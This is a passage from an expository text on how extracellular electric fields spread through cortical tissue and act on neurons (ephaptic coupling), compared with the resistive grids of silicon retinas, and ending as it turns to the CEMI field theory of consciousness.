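According to *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings*, this formula is the standard starting point for interpreting recordings made between neurons. It assumes a medium that is the same everywhere, conducts equally well in all directions and acts as a pure resistance. Brain tissue meets those assumptions only approximately because it contains cell bodies, bundles of fibres and blood vessels. Unlike the grid equation, the formula has no leak term and therefore no space constant. Doubling the distance from the source halves the potential, whether the starting distance is a tenth of a millimetre or a centimetre.

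Because a neuron takes in as much current as it releases, the simplest model of one is a dipole, a source and an equal sink separated by a short distance d. The potential is then the difference between two terms,

V = (I/4πσ)(1/r₁ − 1/r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the distances to the source and the sink. Far from both, r₂ exceeds r₁ by about d cos θ, where θ is the angle from the line that joins them, and the expression becomes

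V = I d cos θ/(4πσr²)

The potentials from the source and the sink nearly cancel, so their sum falls as the inverse square of the distance. It also depends on direction and is zero in the plane halfway between source and sink. Cortical pyramidal cells have long, parallel dendrites, so their dipoles add up when many cells receive input at once. Cells whose dendrites spread evenly in all directions contribute much less.

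Experimenters working with slices of rat cortex used a resistivity of 2.5 to 3.8 ohm-metres. With a resistivity of 3 ohm-metres, the formula gives a potential of 0.24 millivolts and a field of 2.4 volts per metre at a distance of 0.1 millimetres from a pipette injecting 100 nanoamperes. (One volt per metre equals one millivolt per millimetre.) Next to cells between 0.05 and 0.15 millimetres from such a pipette, the experimenters measured averages of 0.28 millivolts and 3.0 volts per metre, with a large spread from cell to cell. At 1 millimetre, the formula gives a potential of 24 microvolts. If the same current returned through a sink 0.2 millimetres from the source, the potential along the line through both would be only 4.8 microvolts at 1 millimetre and 0.19 microvolts at 5 millimetres.

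### Why the delay is negligible

These formulas describe a steady current, but neural currents change constantly. The formulas still hold at each instant if the field adjusts much faster than the currents change.

Changes in a field travel as electromagnetic waves, which move more slowly in tissue than in empty space, as *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* points out. In a medium that acts mainly as a resistance, a wave of frequency f travels at

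v = √(4πf/μσ)

where μ is the magnetic permeability, about the same in tissue as in a vacuum. For a rhythm of 100 cycles per second and the conductivity used above, v is about 55 kilometres per second. The change crosses a centimetre of cortex in about 0.2 microseconds, while one cycle of the rhythm lasts 10 milliseconds. Slower rhythms travel more slowly, but their cycles are longer still.

The tissue would cause a second kind of delay if it stored charge like a capacitor. Its impedance, the opposition to an alternating current, would then change with frequency. Measurements in the primary visual cortex of living monkeys showed no such change between 10 and 5,000 cycles per second. The impedance was uniform within the grey matter and the same in every direction parallel to the surface. The experimenters passed current through one pair of electrodes and measured the voltage with another,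 because charge gathers on an electrode that carries current and distorts its reading. Earlier measurements that disagreed had used the same two electrodes to pass current and measure voltage.

Gomes and colleagues later reported that the impedance of the extracellular space is about a thousand times higher than the accepted value and varies with frequency. If so, the same currents would produce potentials about a thousand times larger, since V is proportional to 1/σ. One of the electrodes was inside a cell, so the current also had to cross the cell's membrane. Barbour (2017), in *Analysis of Claims that the Brain Extracellular Impedance Is High and Non-resistive*, attributed the result to a failure to correct properly for the membrane's large impedance. *Multimodal Modeling of Neural Network Activity*, which describes software for simulating brain recordings, also concludes that conductivity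 depends at most weakly on frequency.

### How local is the local field potential?

Knowing how the potential of one dipole spreads is not enough to locate the source of a recorded signal. *Local contribution to the somatosensory evoked potentials in rat's thalamus* lists published estimates of the distance between source and electrode, ranging from about 250 micrometres to several millimetres, and finds no consensus.

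The short estimates came from visual cortex. In 2009 Katzner and colleagues concluded that local field potentials reflect activity within about 250 micrometres of the electrode. Cells there respond most strongly to edges of a particular orientation, and cells tuned to different orientations lie close together, so a signal that is sharply selective for orientation must come from a small area. Before measuring the selectivity, the group subtracted the average response to all orientations.

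In *How Local Is the Local Field Potential?*, Kajikawa and Schroeder (2011) objected that this subtraction removes the part of the signal that has spread from elsewhere. They recorded from the auditory cortex of six awake macaques, using probes with 23 contacts in a row. Auditory cortex is laid out by pitch, at about 1 millimetre per octave, so a tone six octaves from a site's preferred pitch excites cells about 6 millimetres away. The local field potential still responded to such distant tones, even though nearby cells no longer fired in response to them. When they subtracted the mean as Katzner's group had done, the potential became as sharply tuned as the firing.

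They also needed to show that weak local synapses did not produce the response to distant tones, so they calculated the current source density, a measure of the current entering and leaving cells near each contact. It comes from the second derivative of the potential with distance. A potential that has spread from far away changes almost linearly from one contact to the next, so its second derivative is close to zero. At one example site, tones far from the preferred pitch produced negligible local currents, although the potential was still about 20% of its peak. Potentials recalculated from the local currents matched the recorded ones near the preferred pitch but diverged from them more than about an octave away.

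In a separate test, Kajikawa and Schroeder played bursts of noise and tracked one component of the response as they recorded at sites above auditory cortex, in other brain areas. Its amplitude fell to about half its peak at 6 millimetres above auditory cortex and to 5–10% of its peak at 12 millimetres. They could still detect it at the brain's surface, about 18 millimetres up. They considered this consistent with a potential that varies as 1/r, but the signal fell by a factor of five to ten between 6 and 12 millimetres. A 1/r potential would fall by a factor of two over that range, and the potential of a single dipole by a factor of four. The steeper drop may be due to the position of the reference electrode, which sat above the brain's outer covering, because a probe records the difference between its potential and the reference's, and that difference shrinks as the probe approaches the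 reference.

The size of the active area also matters. A disc of cortex of radius a, covered evenly with dipoles that point out of its surface, produces a potential at height z above its centre that is proportional to

1 − z/√(z² + a²)

Above a patch of radius a, the potential falls to half its surface value at a height of 0.58a. That is about 0.6 millimetres for a patch 1 millimetre in radius and about 6 millimetres for one 10 millimetres in radius. The potential from a loud noise that excites much of auditory cortex should therefore reach much farther than the potential from a small visual stimulus that excites a small patch.

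Timing has a similar effect. If 10,000 distant cells receive the same input together, their potentials add up to 10,000 times that of one cell. If their inputs are independent, most of the contributions cancel and the typical sum is only about 100 times that of one cell. In computer models, too, the signal comes from within a few hundred micrometres when the inputs are uncorrelated, and otherwise from as far away as the correlated activity extends. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right, under different conditions. In *Local field potentials reflect multiple spatial scales in V4*, Mineault, Zanos and Pack (2013) separated a local and a widespread part of the signal in recordings from two macaques. The local part came from within about 350 micrometres of the electrode, and the other was shared across all of V4, an intermediate visual area.

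Correlation may also explain a disagreement about frequency. Kajikawa and Schroeder found that five frequency bands between 1 and 256 cycles per second spread equally far, as expected in a resistive medium. Dubey and Ray (2016), in *Spatial spread of local field potential is band-pass in the primary visual cortex*, found that rhythms of 60 to 150 cycles per second spread farther than slower and faster ones. If the tissue conducts all frequencies equally well, the difference must come from the sources, for example from how large an area takes part in each rhythm.

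However, cells are affected by the field rather than the potential, and the field is weak over such distances. A potential of 0.5 millivolts that fell by half over 6 millimetres would have an average field of only about 0.04 volts per metre.

### How a field changes the voltage across a membrane

If the potential outside a neuron rose equally everywhere, the potential inside would rise with it and the voltage across the membrane would stay the same. But a field makes the outside more positive at one end of the cell than at the other. The potential inside does not match this difference exactly, because current can flow along the inside of the cell and reduce it.

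To see how large the effect is, treat the neuron as a thin closed tube of length 2ℓ in a uniform field E that points along it. Let x be the distance from the middle, λ the tube's own space constant, set by its internal resistance and the leakiness of its membrane, and Vₘ the change in voltage across the membrane. The cable equation gives

λ² d²Vₘ/dx² = Vₘ

No current can flow out through the closed ends, so the potential inside is level there. The membrane voltage must then change at the same rate as the potential outside, which means that dVₘ/dx = E at both ends. The solution is

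Vₘ(x) = Eλ sinh(x/λ)/cosh(ℓ/λ)

When a thin, tube-shaped cell lies along an electric field, the inside of one end becomes more positive by Eλ tanh(ℓ/λ), the inside of the other end becomes more negative by the same amount, and the middle does not change. Here E is the field strength, λ is the space constant, and ℓ is half the cell's length. For a cell 1 millimetre long with a space constant of 0.5 millimetres, a field of 1 volt per metre changes the voltage at each end by 0.38 millivolts. The same cell at right angles to the field would hardly respond.

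In the experiments on rat cortex mentioned above, the experimenters blocked synapses with drugs and placed up to 12 pipettes inside and around single pyramidal cells. A field of about 3 volts per metre that alternated once a second changed the measured membrane voltage at the cell body by 0.16 millivolts, or about 0.05 millivolts for each volt per metre. This is lower than the figure for the tube's ends, which is unsurprising because the cell body is not at the tip of the cell and the pipette's field weakened along the cell's length. At 100 cycles per second the change was still 0.14 millivolts. Current injected directly into a cell has much less effect at such frequencies, because the membrane's capacitance absorbs it.

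### From small voltages to the timing of spikes

A resting neuron fires only if its membrane potential changes by roughly 25 millivolts. Natural activity in the living brain typically produces fields below 5 volts per metre, which by the measured figure would shift the potential by about a quarter of a millivolt. The rat experiments showed how such a small change could still matter.

The group injected a steady current into each cell, strong enough to make it fire two to four times a second, and then switched on the external field. The field changed the timing of the spikes without adding any, so that they came more often at one phase of its cycle. At one cycle per second, a field of 0.74 volts per metre had a statistically significant effect, but at 30 cycles per second, only a field of about 5.6 volts per metre did. When the group recorded from four neighbouring cells at once, their spikes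 clustered around the same phase even though no synapses were active.

The likely explanation is that the field changes when a cell already approaching its threshold will spike. If the cell's voltage takes 100 milliseconds to climb the last 10 millivolts, an extra 0.5 millivolts makes it spike 5 milliseconds earlier. The shift is larger when the voltage climbs more slowly. The effect also lasts only while the field keeps its sign, which would help explain why slow fields are more effective.

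The fields were as strong as natural ones, and because the synapses were blocked, the fields could only have affected the cells directly. However, the fields came from a pipette, and the cells received a steady current instead of the irregular barrage of synaptic inputs in a living brain. Even without synaptic input, the random voltage fluctuations in such cells were 0.2 to 0.4 millivolts, about as large as the effect of the field.

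### Fields that act on a whole network

Cells that excite one another can amplify a small shift in electric potential that they all share. Fröhlich and McCormick (2010), in *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity*, tested this in slices of ferret visual cortex that still produced the slow oscillation, a rhythm of deep sleep in which cells alternate together between activity and silence. Weak electric fields applied across the slice, including fields that copied recordings from living animals, strengthened the rhythm and synchronized it with the field. The threshold for these effects was about 0.5 volts per metre, which is within the range found in the living brain.

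A network's response to an applied field does not show that it also responds to the field it generates itself. To test this, Fröhlich and McCormick connected the slice to an electronic circuit that followed its activity and applied a matching field in real time. The cells became more synchronised when the applied field reinforced the slice's own field, and less synchronised when its polarity was reversed. *Rational design of transcranial current stimulation (TCS) through mechanistic insights into cortical network dynamics* presents this combination of tissue and electronics as a way to show that the brain's own fields have a causal role, which earlier experiments with artificial waveforms could not do. In Scientific American's *Cortical Call Out*, the neuroscientist Paulsen singled out the opposing field as the important test, because its effect suggested that the slice's natural field had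 been contributing to the synchrony.

The inference depends on how well the applied field matched the natural one. Plates on either side of a slice produce a uniform field across millimetres of tissue, while a natural field varies from place to place. A slice might respond to a uniform field in either direction without depending much on its own field.

### Waves that cross a cut

Another way to test natural fields is to cut every synaptic connection between two pieces of tissue and see whether one still influences the other. For *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* (2021), Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues cut slices of visual cortex from top to bottom and left the two halves touching. Each half then produced its own slow oscillation. To control the rhythm on one side, the group repeatedly released tiny amounts of glutamate, the main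 excitatory chemical at synapses.

Each burst of activity measured about 530 microvolts where it arose and produced a much smaller signal on the other side of the cut. This signal averaged 6.7 microvolts at 1.5 millimetres and 3.5 microvolts at 3 millimetres. It persisted when the group put a sheet of Teflon between the halves, so glutamate or potassium seeping across could not explain it. Current could presumably still flow around the sheet through the surrounding fluid.

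The rhythm also crossed the cut. When Rebollo and colleagues sped up or slowed down the bursts on one side, the burst frequency on the other side changed in the same direction in 10 of 16 slices. The two frequencies did not become equal, and the change took about 17 seconds. Changes on the driven side accounted for 42% of the variation on the other side (15 changes in 10 slices).

In the most informative control, the group turned one half upside down, so that its upper layers lay beside the lower layers of its neighbour. An echo of similar strength still crossed the cut, but in the three slices tested this way the rhythm no longer followed. Turning the tissue over should change the effect of an electric field, because the field makes the upper end of a pyramidal cell more positive inside in one orientation and more negative in the other. It should make little difference to the effect of a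 leaked chemical or a mechanical disturbance.

The strength of the field is harder to explain. The potential changed by about 3 microvolts over the 1.5 millimetres between the two recording sites, a field of only 0.002 volts per metre, which is about 250 times weaker than Fröhlich and McCormick's threshold. The field along the dendrites, at right angles to the line between the sites, may have been stronger, and cells next to the cut must have been in a stronger field than those at the electrodes. In a computer model by Rebollo and colleagues, connections within each half also amplified a very small effect. However, nobody measured the field that acted on the responding cells.

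They also fitted the decline of the echo at ten positions and obtained a power of 2.1, close to the dipole's 1/r². But the averages quoted above fall by a factor of only 1.9 when the distance doubles, not the factor of 4 expected from 1/r². The experiment is therefore better evidence that a field crosses the cut than that the field follows a particular law.

In 2019 Chiang and colleagues reported slow waves that regenerate themselves in slices of the hippocampus, a folded strip of older cortex important for memory. The waves moved at about 0.1 metres per second without synaptic transmission and could cross a complete cut. *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction and Generate Interference* describes a later experiment in which a laser set off weaker oscillations, too small to make cells fire. These also crossed a cut, at 0.10 to 0.13 metres per second,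 and in six slices their speed was much the same at 5, 10, 20 and 50 cycles per second.

These speeds are far too low for passive spread, which would carry the potential across the slice within a microsecond. They suggest that the field changes the voltage of nearby cells, whose currents then extend the field to the next cells, with a delay at each step.

Electric fields spread activity between neurons unusually easily in the hippocampus because its cells are densely packed in neat layers. *Fields or firings?* (Hunt and Jones, 2023) reports that Chiang and colleagues warned their findings might not apply to slow waves in the rest of the cortex, where the layout is more varied and long-distance propagation is more likely to be synaptic. Hunt and Jones add that later experiments from the same laboratory found field effects in cortical tissue and in living, anaesthetised rats.

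### Evidence from the living brain

Researchers cannot block all the synapses in an intact brain or cut the tissue apart without disrupting the normal activity they want to study. Pinotsis, Fridman and Miller (2023) acknowledge in *Cytoelectric coupling* that ephaptic effects are difficult to isolate in an intact brain, but they propose that electric fields organise groups of neurons and even act on the protein scaffolding inside and around the cells.

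Their case draws on models fitted to recordings, not on experiments that changed the field. In the most relevant analysis, two macaques remembered one of six positions on a screen for three quarters of a second and then looked toward it. Arrays of 32 electrodes recorded local field potentials in each of two frontal areas that control eye movements. One model described the neurons' activity through their connections alone. Another added a term proportional to the extracellular potential, and reduced to the first model when that term's strength was zero. The analysis compared how well the models fit the data and tested whether past values of the field improved predictions of later neural activity. The results favoured an influence of the field on the neurons in both areas.

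This is much weaker evidence than a change in rhythm across a cut. A model calculated the field from activity inferred from the same electrodes, so the field was not an independent measurement. One variable can also help predict another without causing it, for instance when both depend on a third that the electrodes did not record. In the theoretical part of the argument, the field is a slow quantity that controls fast neurons. But the field follows the currents that produce it with almost no delay, so it can be slower than the activity of single cells only in the sense that an average over many cells is steadier than the activity of each one.

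### Are the fields too weak to matter?

Most neuroscientists have doubted that ephaptic coupling matters outside a few special circuits. Shifman and Lewis (2017), in an abstract for the 26th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting, called this the general assumption and noted that fields are diffuse and unselective compared with synapses. A field affects every suitably oriented cell in the region, rather than one particular cell as a synapse does. Critics can also point out that local field potentials and spikes would rise and fall together even if the field did nothing, because the same synaptic currents produce both.

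Those who think weak fields matter usually argue that the fields can shift the timing of spikes without having to trigger them, and that they shift many cells in the same way at once. Synaptic noise is larger, but it differs from cell to cell and partly cancels across a population. Weiss and Faber, in *Field effects in the CNS play functional roles*, also argued that interactions within layered networks amplify weak fields. They considered field effects well established in epilepsy, when huge numbers of cells fire together, but thought their role in the healthy brain was less clear.

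Experiments in brain slices show that electric fields do more than accompany spikes. Cells responded when experimenters changed the field, and an influence remained when they removed the synapses. Correlations recorded in living animals are weaker evidence, because the fields there could still be a by-product of spiking. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (2026) attributes the revival of interest since the 2000s partly to electrode arrays and better computer models. No experiment has yet settled the question in living animals. To do so, experimenters would need to cancel the natural field in a behaving animal, leave its synapses alone and show that perception or behaviour changed.

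Current evidence suggests that natural electric fields can influence cortical neurons, and it is strongest for slow fields when many aligned cells are active together. Researchers do not yet know how much these fields contribute to ordinary brain function compared with synapses, which act far more strongly on particular cells.

### Special circuits in the cerebellum and retina

Field effects are easier to demonstrate where cells lie in unusually close contact. In the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, basket cell fibres form a dense brush around the start of a Purkinje cell's output fibre. *Increased understanding of complex neuronal circuits in the cerebellar cortex* explains that the brush has almost no synapses, yet inhibition reaches the Purkinje cell too early to come from a chemical synapse. Current from the brush changes the potential just outside the Purkinje cell's fibre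 and briefly makes the cell less likely to fire.

The retina may use a similar arrangement in the layer that the first silicon retinas imitated. The tips of horizontal cells push into pockets at the base of each cone, where the cone releases glutamate. These tips contain channels that open into the gap between the cells. Light on the surrounding cones makes the horizontal cell more negative inside, which draws more current through the channels. The current reaches them through the gap, which has a high resistance because it is so narrow, so the potential there falls slightly below that of the fluid elsewhere.

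The potential inside the cone has not changed, but the fluid outside its base is now more negative. This shifts the voltage across the membrane there in the direction that opens calcium channels, so the cone releases more glutamate. Light on the cone itself would reduce the release, so the horizontal cells can oppose the cone's signal by changing the potential outside it.

In experiments, blocking or removing the channels weakens this feedback, which supports the idea. But changes in acidity within the gap also affect the cone's calcium channels, and physiologists disagree about how much of the feedback each mechanism provides. The effect depends on a gap far narrower than the distances over which local field potentials spread, so it provides little evidence about whether fields coordinate large areas of cortex.

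Mead and Mahowald's first chip had no counterpart to this gap and left the subtraction to the amplifier in each pixel.

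## Where the grid and the cortical field agree and where they differ

Ohm's law and the conservation of charge govern both a resistive grid and cortical tissue, so the Laplacian appears in both equations. On a flat grid with many nodes per space constant, the settled voltage satisfies

L²∇²V = V − U

where U is the input voltage. In tissue with a uniform conductivity σ, the potential satisfies

σ∇²V = −s

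where s is the current that cells release into each unit of volume. The V on the right of the grid's equation comes from the leak. A grid with no leak, driven by injected currents, would obey the tissue's equation with 1/R in place of σ.

Both equations are linear, so the effects of separate sources add. Both media are also reciprocal, meaning that a current entering at point A changes the potential at point B by as much as the same current entering at B would change it at A. *Cell-type dependence of effects from transcranial electric brain stimulation* (Dahle, Einevoll and Ness, 2026) uses this symmetry to study 1,035 model neurons. For a given current into the cell body, the neurons that would add most to a scalp recording are also the ones most affected by current applied at the scalp. The amplifier in a silicon retina is not reciprocal, because it reads a node's voltage but draws practically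 no current from it, and so does not affect the grid.

| Feature | Grid in a silicon retina | Cortical tissue |
|---|---|---|
| What spreads | Voltage, carried by mobile charge in transistors and wires | Potential, carried by ions in fluid |
| Settled equation | L²∇²V = V − U | σ∇²V = −s |
| Dimensions | Two | Three |
| Fall with distance | Nearly exponential beyond L | 1/r from one source, 1/r² from a nearby source and sink |
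| Delay | Microseconds to tens of milliseconds, depending on the design | About 0.2 microseconds per centimetre at 100 cycles per second |
| Field strength | Roughly 100 millivolts per millimetre | About 0.5 to 4 millivolts per millimetre in most rhythms |
| What drives the medium | A light receptor at each node | The currents of all active cells |
| What responds to it | An amplifier at each node | The membranes of suitably oriented cells |
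| Origin of the coupling | The designer draws every link | Unavoidable wherever cells pass current into a conducting fluid |

Electrical coupling between neurons is unavoidable, but anatomy can strengthen it. The brush of basket cell fibres in the cerebellum does this by confining current around the Purkinje cell, according to *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons*. Most of the cortex has no such structure.

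### The leak and the distance law

The table below compares a square grid (L = 10) with the two laws for tissue. Each column is scaled to 100% at a distance of one node. The last column assumes that the source and sink are much closer together than one node.

| Distance (nodes) | Square grid, L = 10 (%) | 1/r (%) | 1/r² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 37 | 20 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 1 |
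| 20 | 4.6 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.0007 | 1 | 0.01 |

At short distances, the grid's signal stays stronger than either the 1/r or the 1/r² law predicts for tissue. It drops below the 1/r signal at about 19 nodes and below the 1/r² signal at about 67, which is more than the width of Mead and Mahowald's 48-node chip. By 100 nodes, however, the 1/r signal is about 1,400 times as large as the grid's, because the leak gives the grid a fixed length scale that tissue lacks.

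The difference matters more when many sources act together. In a flat layer, the number of sources in a ring of fixed width grows in proportion to the ring's radius. If each source contributes 1/r and all are in step, every ring adds the same amount, however distant. By contrast, in a grid with L = 10, about 98% of the total comes from within 50 nodes. Real cortical cells fall between these cases because each cell's sink partly cancels its source.

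In cut slices of cortex, a power law fits the fading signal better than diffusion does. Rebollo and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian curve to the signal, the shape expected from a spreading chemical or from a spot of charge on a grid that has not yet settled. On a logarithmic scale, the mean squared error was 1.74 for the best Gaussian and 0.41 for the power law. They did not test the exponential curve of a settled grid.

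### What a grid would need to match it

Removing the leak from a flat grid would give a logarithm, not 1/r. A grid that matched the tissue would need three dimensions as well. In a cubic grid with a leak, the voltage away from the source is proportional to

e^(−r/L)/r

which approaches 1/r as L grows. To stay within 10% of 1/r out to 100 nodes, L must be about 940 nodes, so each leak must be nearly 900,000 times weaker than a lateral link. In the flat grid with L = 10, the leak is only 100 times weaker.

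Even with no leak, an outer boundary held at a fixed voltage would have to be about 1,000 nodes from the source to give the same accuracy. A ball of that radius contains about 4 billion nodes.

A designer who wanted only the distance law could approximate it with several flat grids, because 1/r is a combination of K₀ curves with every possible space constant:

1/r = (2/π) ∫₀^∞ K₀(kr) dk, with k = 1/L

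A circuit could approximate 1/r by adding the voltages of six large grids with space constants (L) of 1, 3.2, 10, 32, 100 and 320 nodes. If the same current enters each grid and the circuit weights each voltage by 1/L, the sum stays within about 15% of 1/r at distances of 3 to 30 nodes. The match would exist only in the circuit's output, because no single medium on the chip would carry the combined signal.

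### Inside the cell and outside it

The closest counterpart of a grid in the cortex is the interior of the cells. Current inside a dendrite flows along a narrow path and leaks out through the membrane, much as current in a chain of nodes flows along the links and escapes through the leaks. The same formula even describes how both treat fast signals. Dahle and colleagues give the effective space constant of a long dendrite at frequency f as

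λ_f = λ √(2/(1 + √(1 + (2πfτ)²)))

where λ is its value for a steady signal and τ is the time constant of the membrane. Replacing λ with L gives the result for a long chain of nodes whose time constant is τ. For a dendrite 2 micrometres thick with the electrical properties they used, the space constant is 1 millimetre for a steady signal but only 0.32 millimetres at 100 cycles per second. The fluid outside has no comparable dependence on frequency.

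Mead and Mahowald copied the path that runs through the inside of cells and crosses from one cell to the next at gap junctions. A gap junction spans only a few nanometres, according to *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain*, so a signal can travel far only by passing through cell after cell. The extracellular field can reach cells that gap junctions don't connect to its source.

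Another difference is that a neuron responds to variation in the extracellular potential along its length, while the output of a silicon retina's amplifier depends on the voltages of a single node and its receptor. Suppose three neighbouring nodes are all at 10 millivolts, and then change to 5, 10 and 15. If the middle pixel's receptor voltage stays the same, its amplifier gives the same output both times. A neuron whose membrane ran past three points with those potentials would respond only to the second pattern.

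A field's effect on the cell body depends on the cell's shape. Dahle and colleagues showed that in a simplified neuron with two opposite dendrites, a uniform field has no effect on the cell body if the dendrites are identical. Their detailed model of a large pyramidal cell, whose upper dendrite is much longer than its lower ones, responded by about 0.2 millivolts to a slow field of 1 millivolt per millimetre. At 1,000 cycles per second, the response was more than 20 times smaller. Above about 60 cycles per second, inhibitory neurons responded more strongly on average than pyramidal cells. A field therefore affects different cells by different amounts, whereas all the amplifiers in a silicon retina are meant to respond in the same way.

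The neuron also affects the medium in turn. Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, solved the equations for the inside of the cells, the membrane and the outside together. Many earlier models calculated the membrane currents first and the field afterwards, so the field could not alter the currents. In one of their simulations, two Purkinje cells with no synapses or gap junctions fired spontaneously, initially 5 milliseconds apart. When the starts of their output fibres were 1 micrometre apart, the cells synchronized in about 8 seconds. At 5 micrometres, they settled at about 1.2 milliseconds apart. The silicon retina works more like the earlier models, since its amplifiers only read the grid. Taba and Boahen's growth-cone circuits are more like neurons, because they also change the medium they sense.

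### Field strength and influence

The pixels of the 1988 chip were about 0.1 millimetres apart. If neighbouring nodes differed by 10 millivolts, the average field between them would be 100 millivolts per millimetre. At a straight edge in a grid with L = 10, a 10-millivolt difference would require a step of 200 millivolts between the inputs on the two sides, so a faint edge would produce a much weaker field. The field is also uneven, because the voltage barely changes along the metal wires and nearly the whole drop occurs in the transistors. If the transistors' channels measured 10 micrometres in total, the field there would be about 1,000 millivolts per millimetre.

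Natural fields in the brain are much weaker than the chip's. *Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain Spontaneous Ca Transients in the Dendritic Tufts* lists published values from behaving animals: 0.5 millivolts per millimetre for the fast gamma rhythm, 1.2 for the slow oscillation and 2 to 4 for theta, a rhythm of the hippocampus. The chip's field is about 25 to 200 times stronger than these fields. During brief events called sharp waves, the field in the hippocampus can reach 8 to 14 millivolts per millimetre.

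These figures describe fields that many cells produce together. Right beside a single active fibre, the field can be as strong as the chip's. When a pyramidal cell fired in Jæger and Tveito's model, the potential fell by about 0.5 millivolts at the start of its output fibre and by 0.2 millivolts at a neighbour's fibre 1 micrometre away. That difference of 0.3 millivolts over a few micrometres is a field on the order of 100 millivolts per millimetre. But the neighbour fired only when they made the fluid 50 times less conductive than normal, and they considered conductivities that low unlikely in healthy tissue.

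A strong field does not necessarily reach far. In a long chain of nodes, making the source 100 times stronger moves the point at which its signal fades to a given level only 4.6 space constants farther out, or 46 nodes when the space constant L is 10 nodes. The same change multiplies the distance by 100 in a medium where the potential falls as 1/r, and by 10 where it falls as 1/r². The chip's field is also confined to the grid's links by design, so a neighbouring circuit without a connection to the grid would not respond to it.

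A field can reach far and still have little effect. *Low frequency transcranial electrical stimulation does not entrain sleep rhythms* reports recordings from inside the human brain during stimulation through the scalp. The strongest current produced at most 0.16 millivolts per millimetre across the recording electrodes, and the sleep rhythms did not synchronise with the stimulation. *Immediate neurophysiological effects of transcranial electrical stimulation* reports that even fields as strong as the brain's own shift a single cell's voltage much less than background synaptic activity does in a living brain.

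*The goo that binds us* (2026), which argues that electric fields have a role in consciousness, cites models in which fields of 1 to 5 millivolts per millimetre shift the timing of spikes by 1 to 3 milliseconds. The importance of such shifts depends on how many cells share them. In the model by Rebollo and colleagues, fields affected only about 1% of a neuron's firing rate when the cells fired independently, as they tend to do in a waking brain. The effect was larger when whole populations were active together, as in deep sleep.

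### In what sense the coupling is continuous

A grid's voltages can take any value within their range, and they change smoothly in time, without the steps of a digital clock. But at room temperature, thermal noise makes the voltage on a 1-picofarad capacitance fluctuate by about 64 microvolts, so node voltages much closer than that are hard to tell apart. The grid in SCAMP-5 also does not run continuously, because it works only during blur instructions.

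A grid is discrete in space, with one voltage per node, so a pattern finer than two nodes cannot appear on it. When L is large, a signal spreads across the grid almost as it would through a continuous material, but the limit on fine patterns remains.

An unbroken transistor channel like the one in Neurotrope1 is also continuous in space, because charge moves through every part of it, but the surrounding circuits connect to it only at separate points. *Linear Resistive networks* similarly compares an ordinary smoothing grid with diffusion in a solid piece of semiconductor.

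The fluid in the cortex is also continuous, but it fills spaces between cell membranes that *Astroglial Isopotentiality and Calcium-Associated Biomagnetic Field Effects on Cortical Neuronal Coupling* describes as narrow and winding, about 20 to 64 nanometres wide. Over a millimetre, thousands of these passages average out and the tissue behaves like a uniform conductor, though it does not within a single gap. The cortex and a grid with a large L therefore both look smooth at large scales, but ions can drift past every membrane along a connected path through the fluid, while a grid has nothing between its links.

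### A closer substitute

The simplest way to obtain a three-dimensional medium without a leak is to use a real one. An insulated chip under a layer of salt solution or conducting gel, with exposed metal contacts on its surface, would avoid the billions of nodes that a cubic grid needs. Current could spread only upward from the surface, which would double the potential but leave the 1/r law unchanged. A device that matched the cortical field more closely than any grid would need the following:

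- The liquid has a resistivity of about 3 ohm-metres, like cortical tissue, and is several times wider and deeper than the distances over which the match must hold.
- Each silicon neuron has two driving contacts, 0.2 millimetres apart, which pass equal and opposite currents into the liquid. The currents follow the neuron's own activity.
- Each neuron also has two sensing contacts 0.5 millimetres apart, and its circuit adds 40% of the voltage between them to its membrane voltage. A field of 1 millivolt per millimetre then shifts the neuron by 0.2 millivolts, as in a pyramidal cell.
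- All the neurons point the same way, so that their fields add up.
- Driving and sensing run continuously, and a separate network of synapses connects the neurons.

The driving and sensing contacts must be separate, as they were in the measurements of cortical impedance. Ordinary electronics can supply the currents. A single neuron would need to drive about 5 microamperes to produce a field of 1 millivolt per millimetre at a distance of 1 millimetre, in line with its contacts. If 10,000 neurons at about that distance drove their currents in synchrony, each would need about half a nanoampere.

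Engineers and physiologists have already built parts of the proposed device. Gkoupidenis and colleagues immersed organic transistors in a shared electrolyte, which is the right kind of medium, but the transistors do not fire spikes. The feedback circuit in *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity* turned a brain slice's activity into an electric field. The proposed device would replace the slice with circuits, and the liquid, rather than a programmed rule, would determine the field at each neuron.

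The chip would also allow tests that are difficult in a brain. An experimenter could switch off every synapse, or swap each neuron's sensing contacts, the equivalent of turning the tissue over. Disconnecting the sensing contacts would remove the field's influence without changing the synapses. If the rhythms then stayed the same, the field would be a by-product, even if its shape closely matched that of the cortical field.

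### What present grids can stand in for

A resistive grid is a good physical model of cells joined by gap junctions, with the same kind of current path and nearly the same equation. It can also represent effects between close neighbours if the circuits act on the grid as well as read it. Rebollo and colleagues simplified the cortex in a similar way, modelling it as columns that affect only their immediate neighbours through the field. In their simulations, a central column with no input of its own synchronised more strongly with the others when it had six neighbours in a hexagonal sheet than when it had two in a chain (0.38 against 0.24, where 1 is perfect synchrony). A hexagonal resistive grid with oscillating circuits as the columns could reproduce this kind of model, because it has the same layout.

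Present grids are poor substitutes for the cortical field where distance or direction matters. They cannot reproduce how activity in one area adds to a recording several space constants away, and an amplifier that reads a single node cannot reproduce the difference between a cell lying along a field and one lying across it. They are also unsuitable for testing whether a field that nobody designed can come to influence the cells that produce it, because engineers designed every path by which a grid's voltage affects a circuit.

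## Would a grid meet the conditions of electromagnetic field theories?

Field theorists usually contrast the brain's electric fields with its wiring. A resistive grid has both. An engineer designed every link in it, and wherever two nodes differ in voltage, there is also an electric field between them. Whether a grid meets a field theory's conditions therefore depends on what the theorist means by a field having an effect.

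### How the CEMI theory works

In McFadden's conscious electromagnetic information (CEMI) theory, neurons and synapses do most of the brain's work in parallel and without awareness. Their currents also produce an electromagnetic field, and McFadden identifies the conscious mind with the information that this field brings together.

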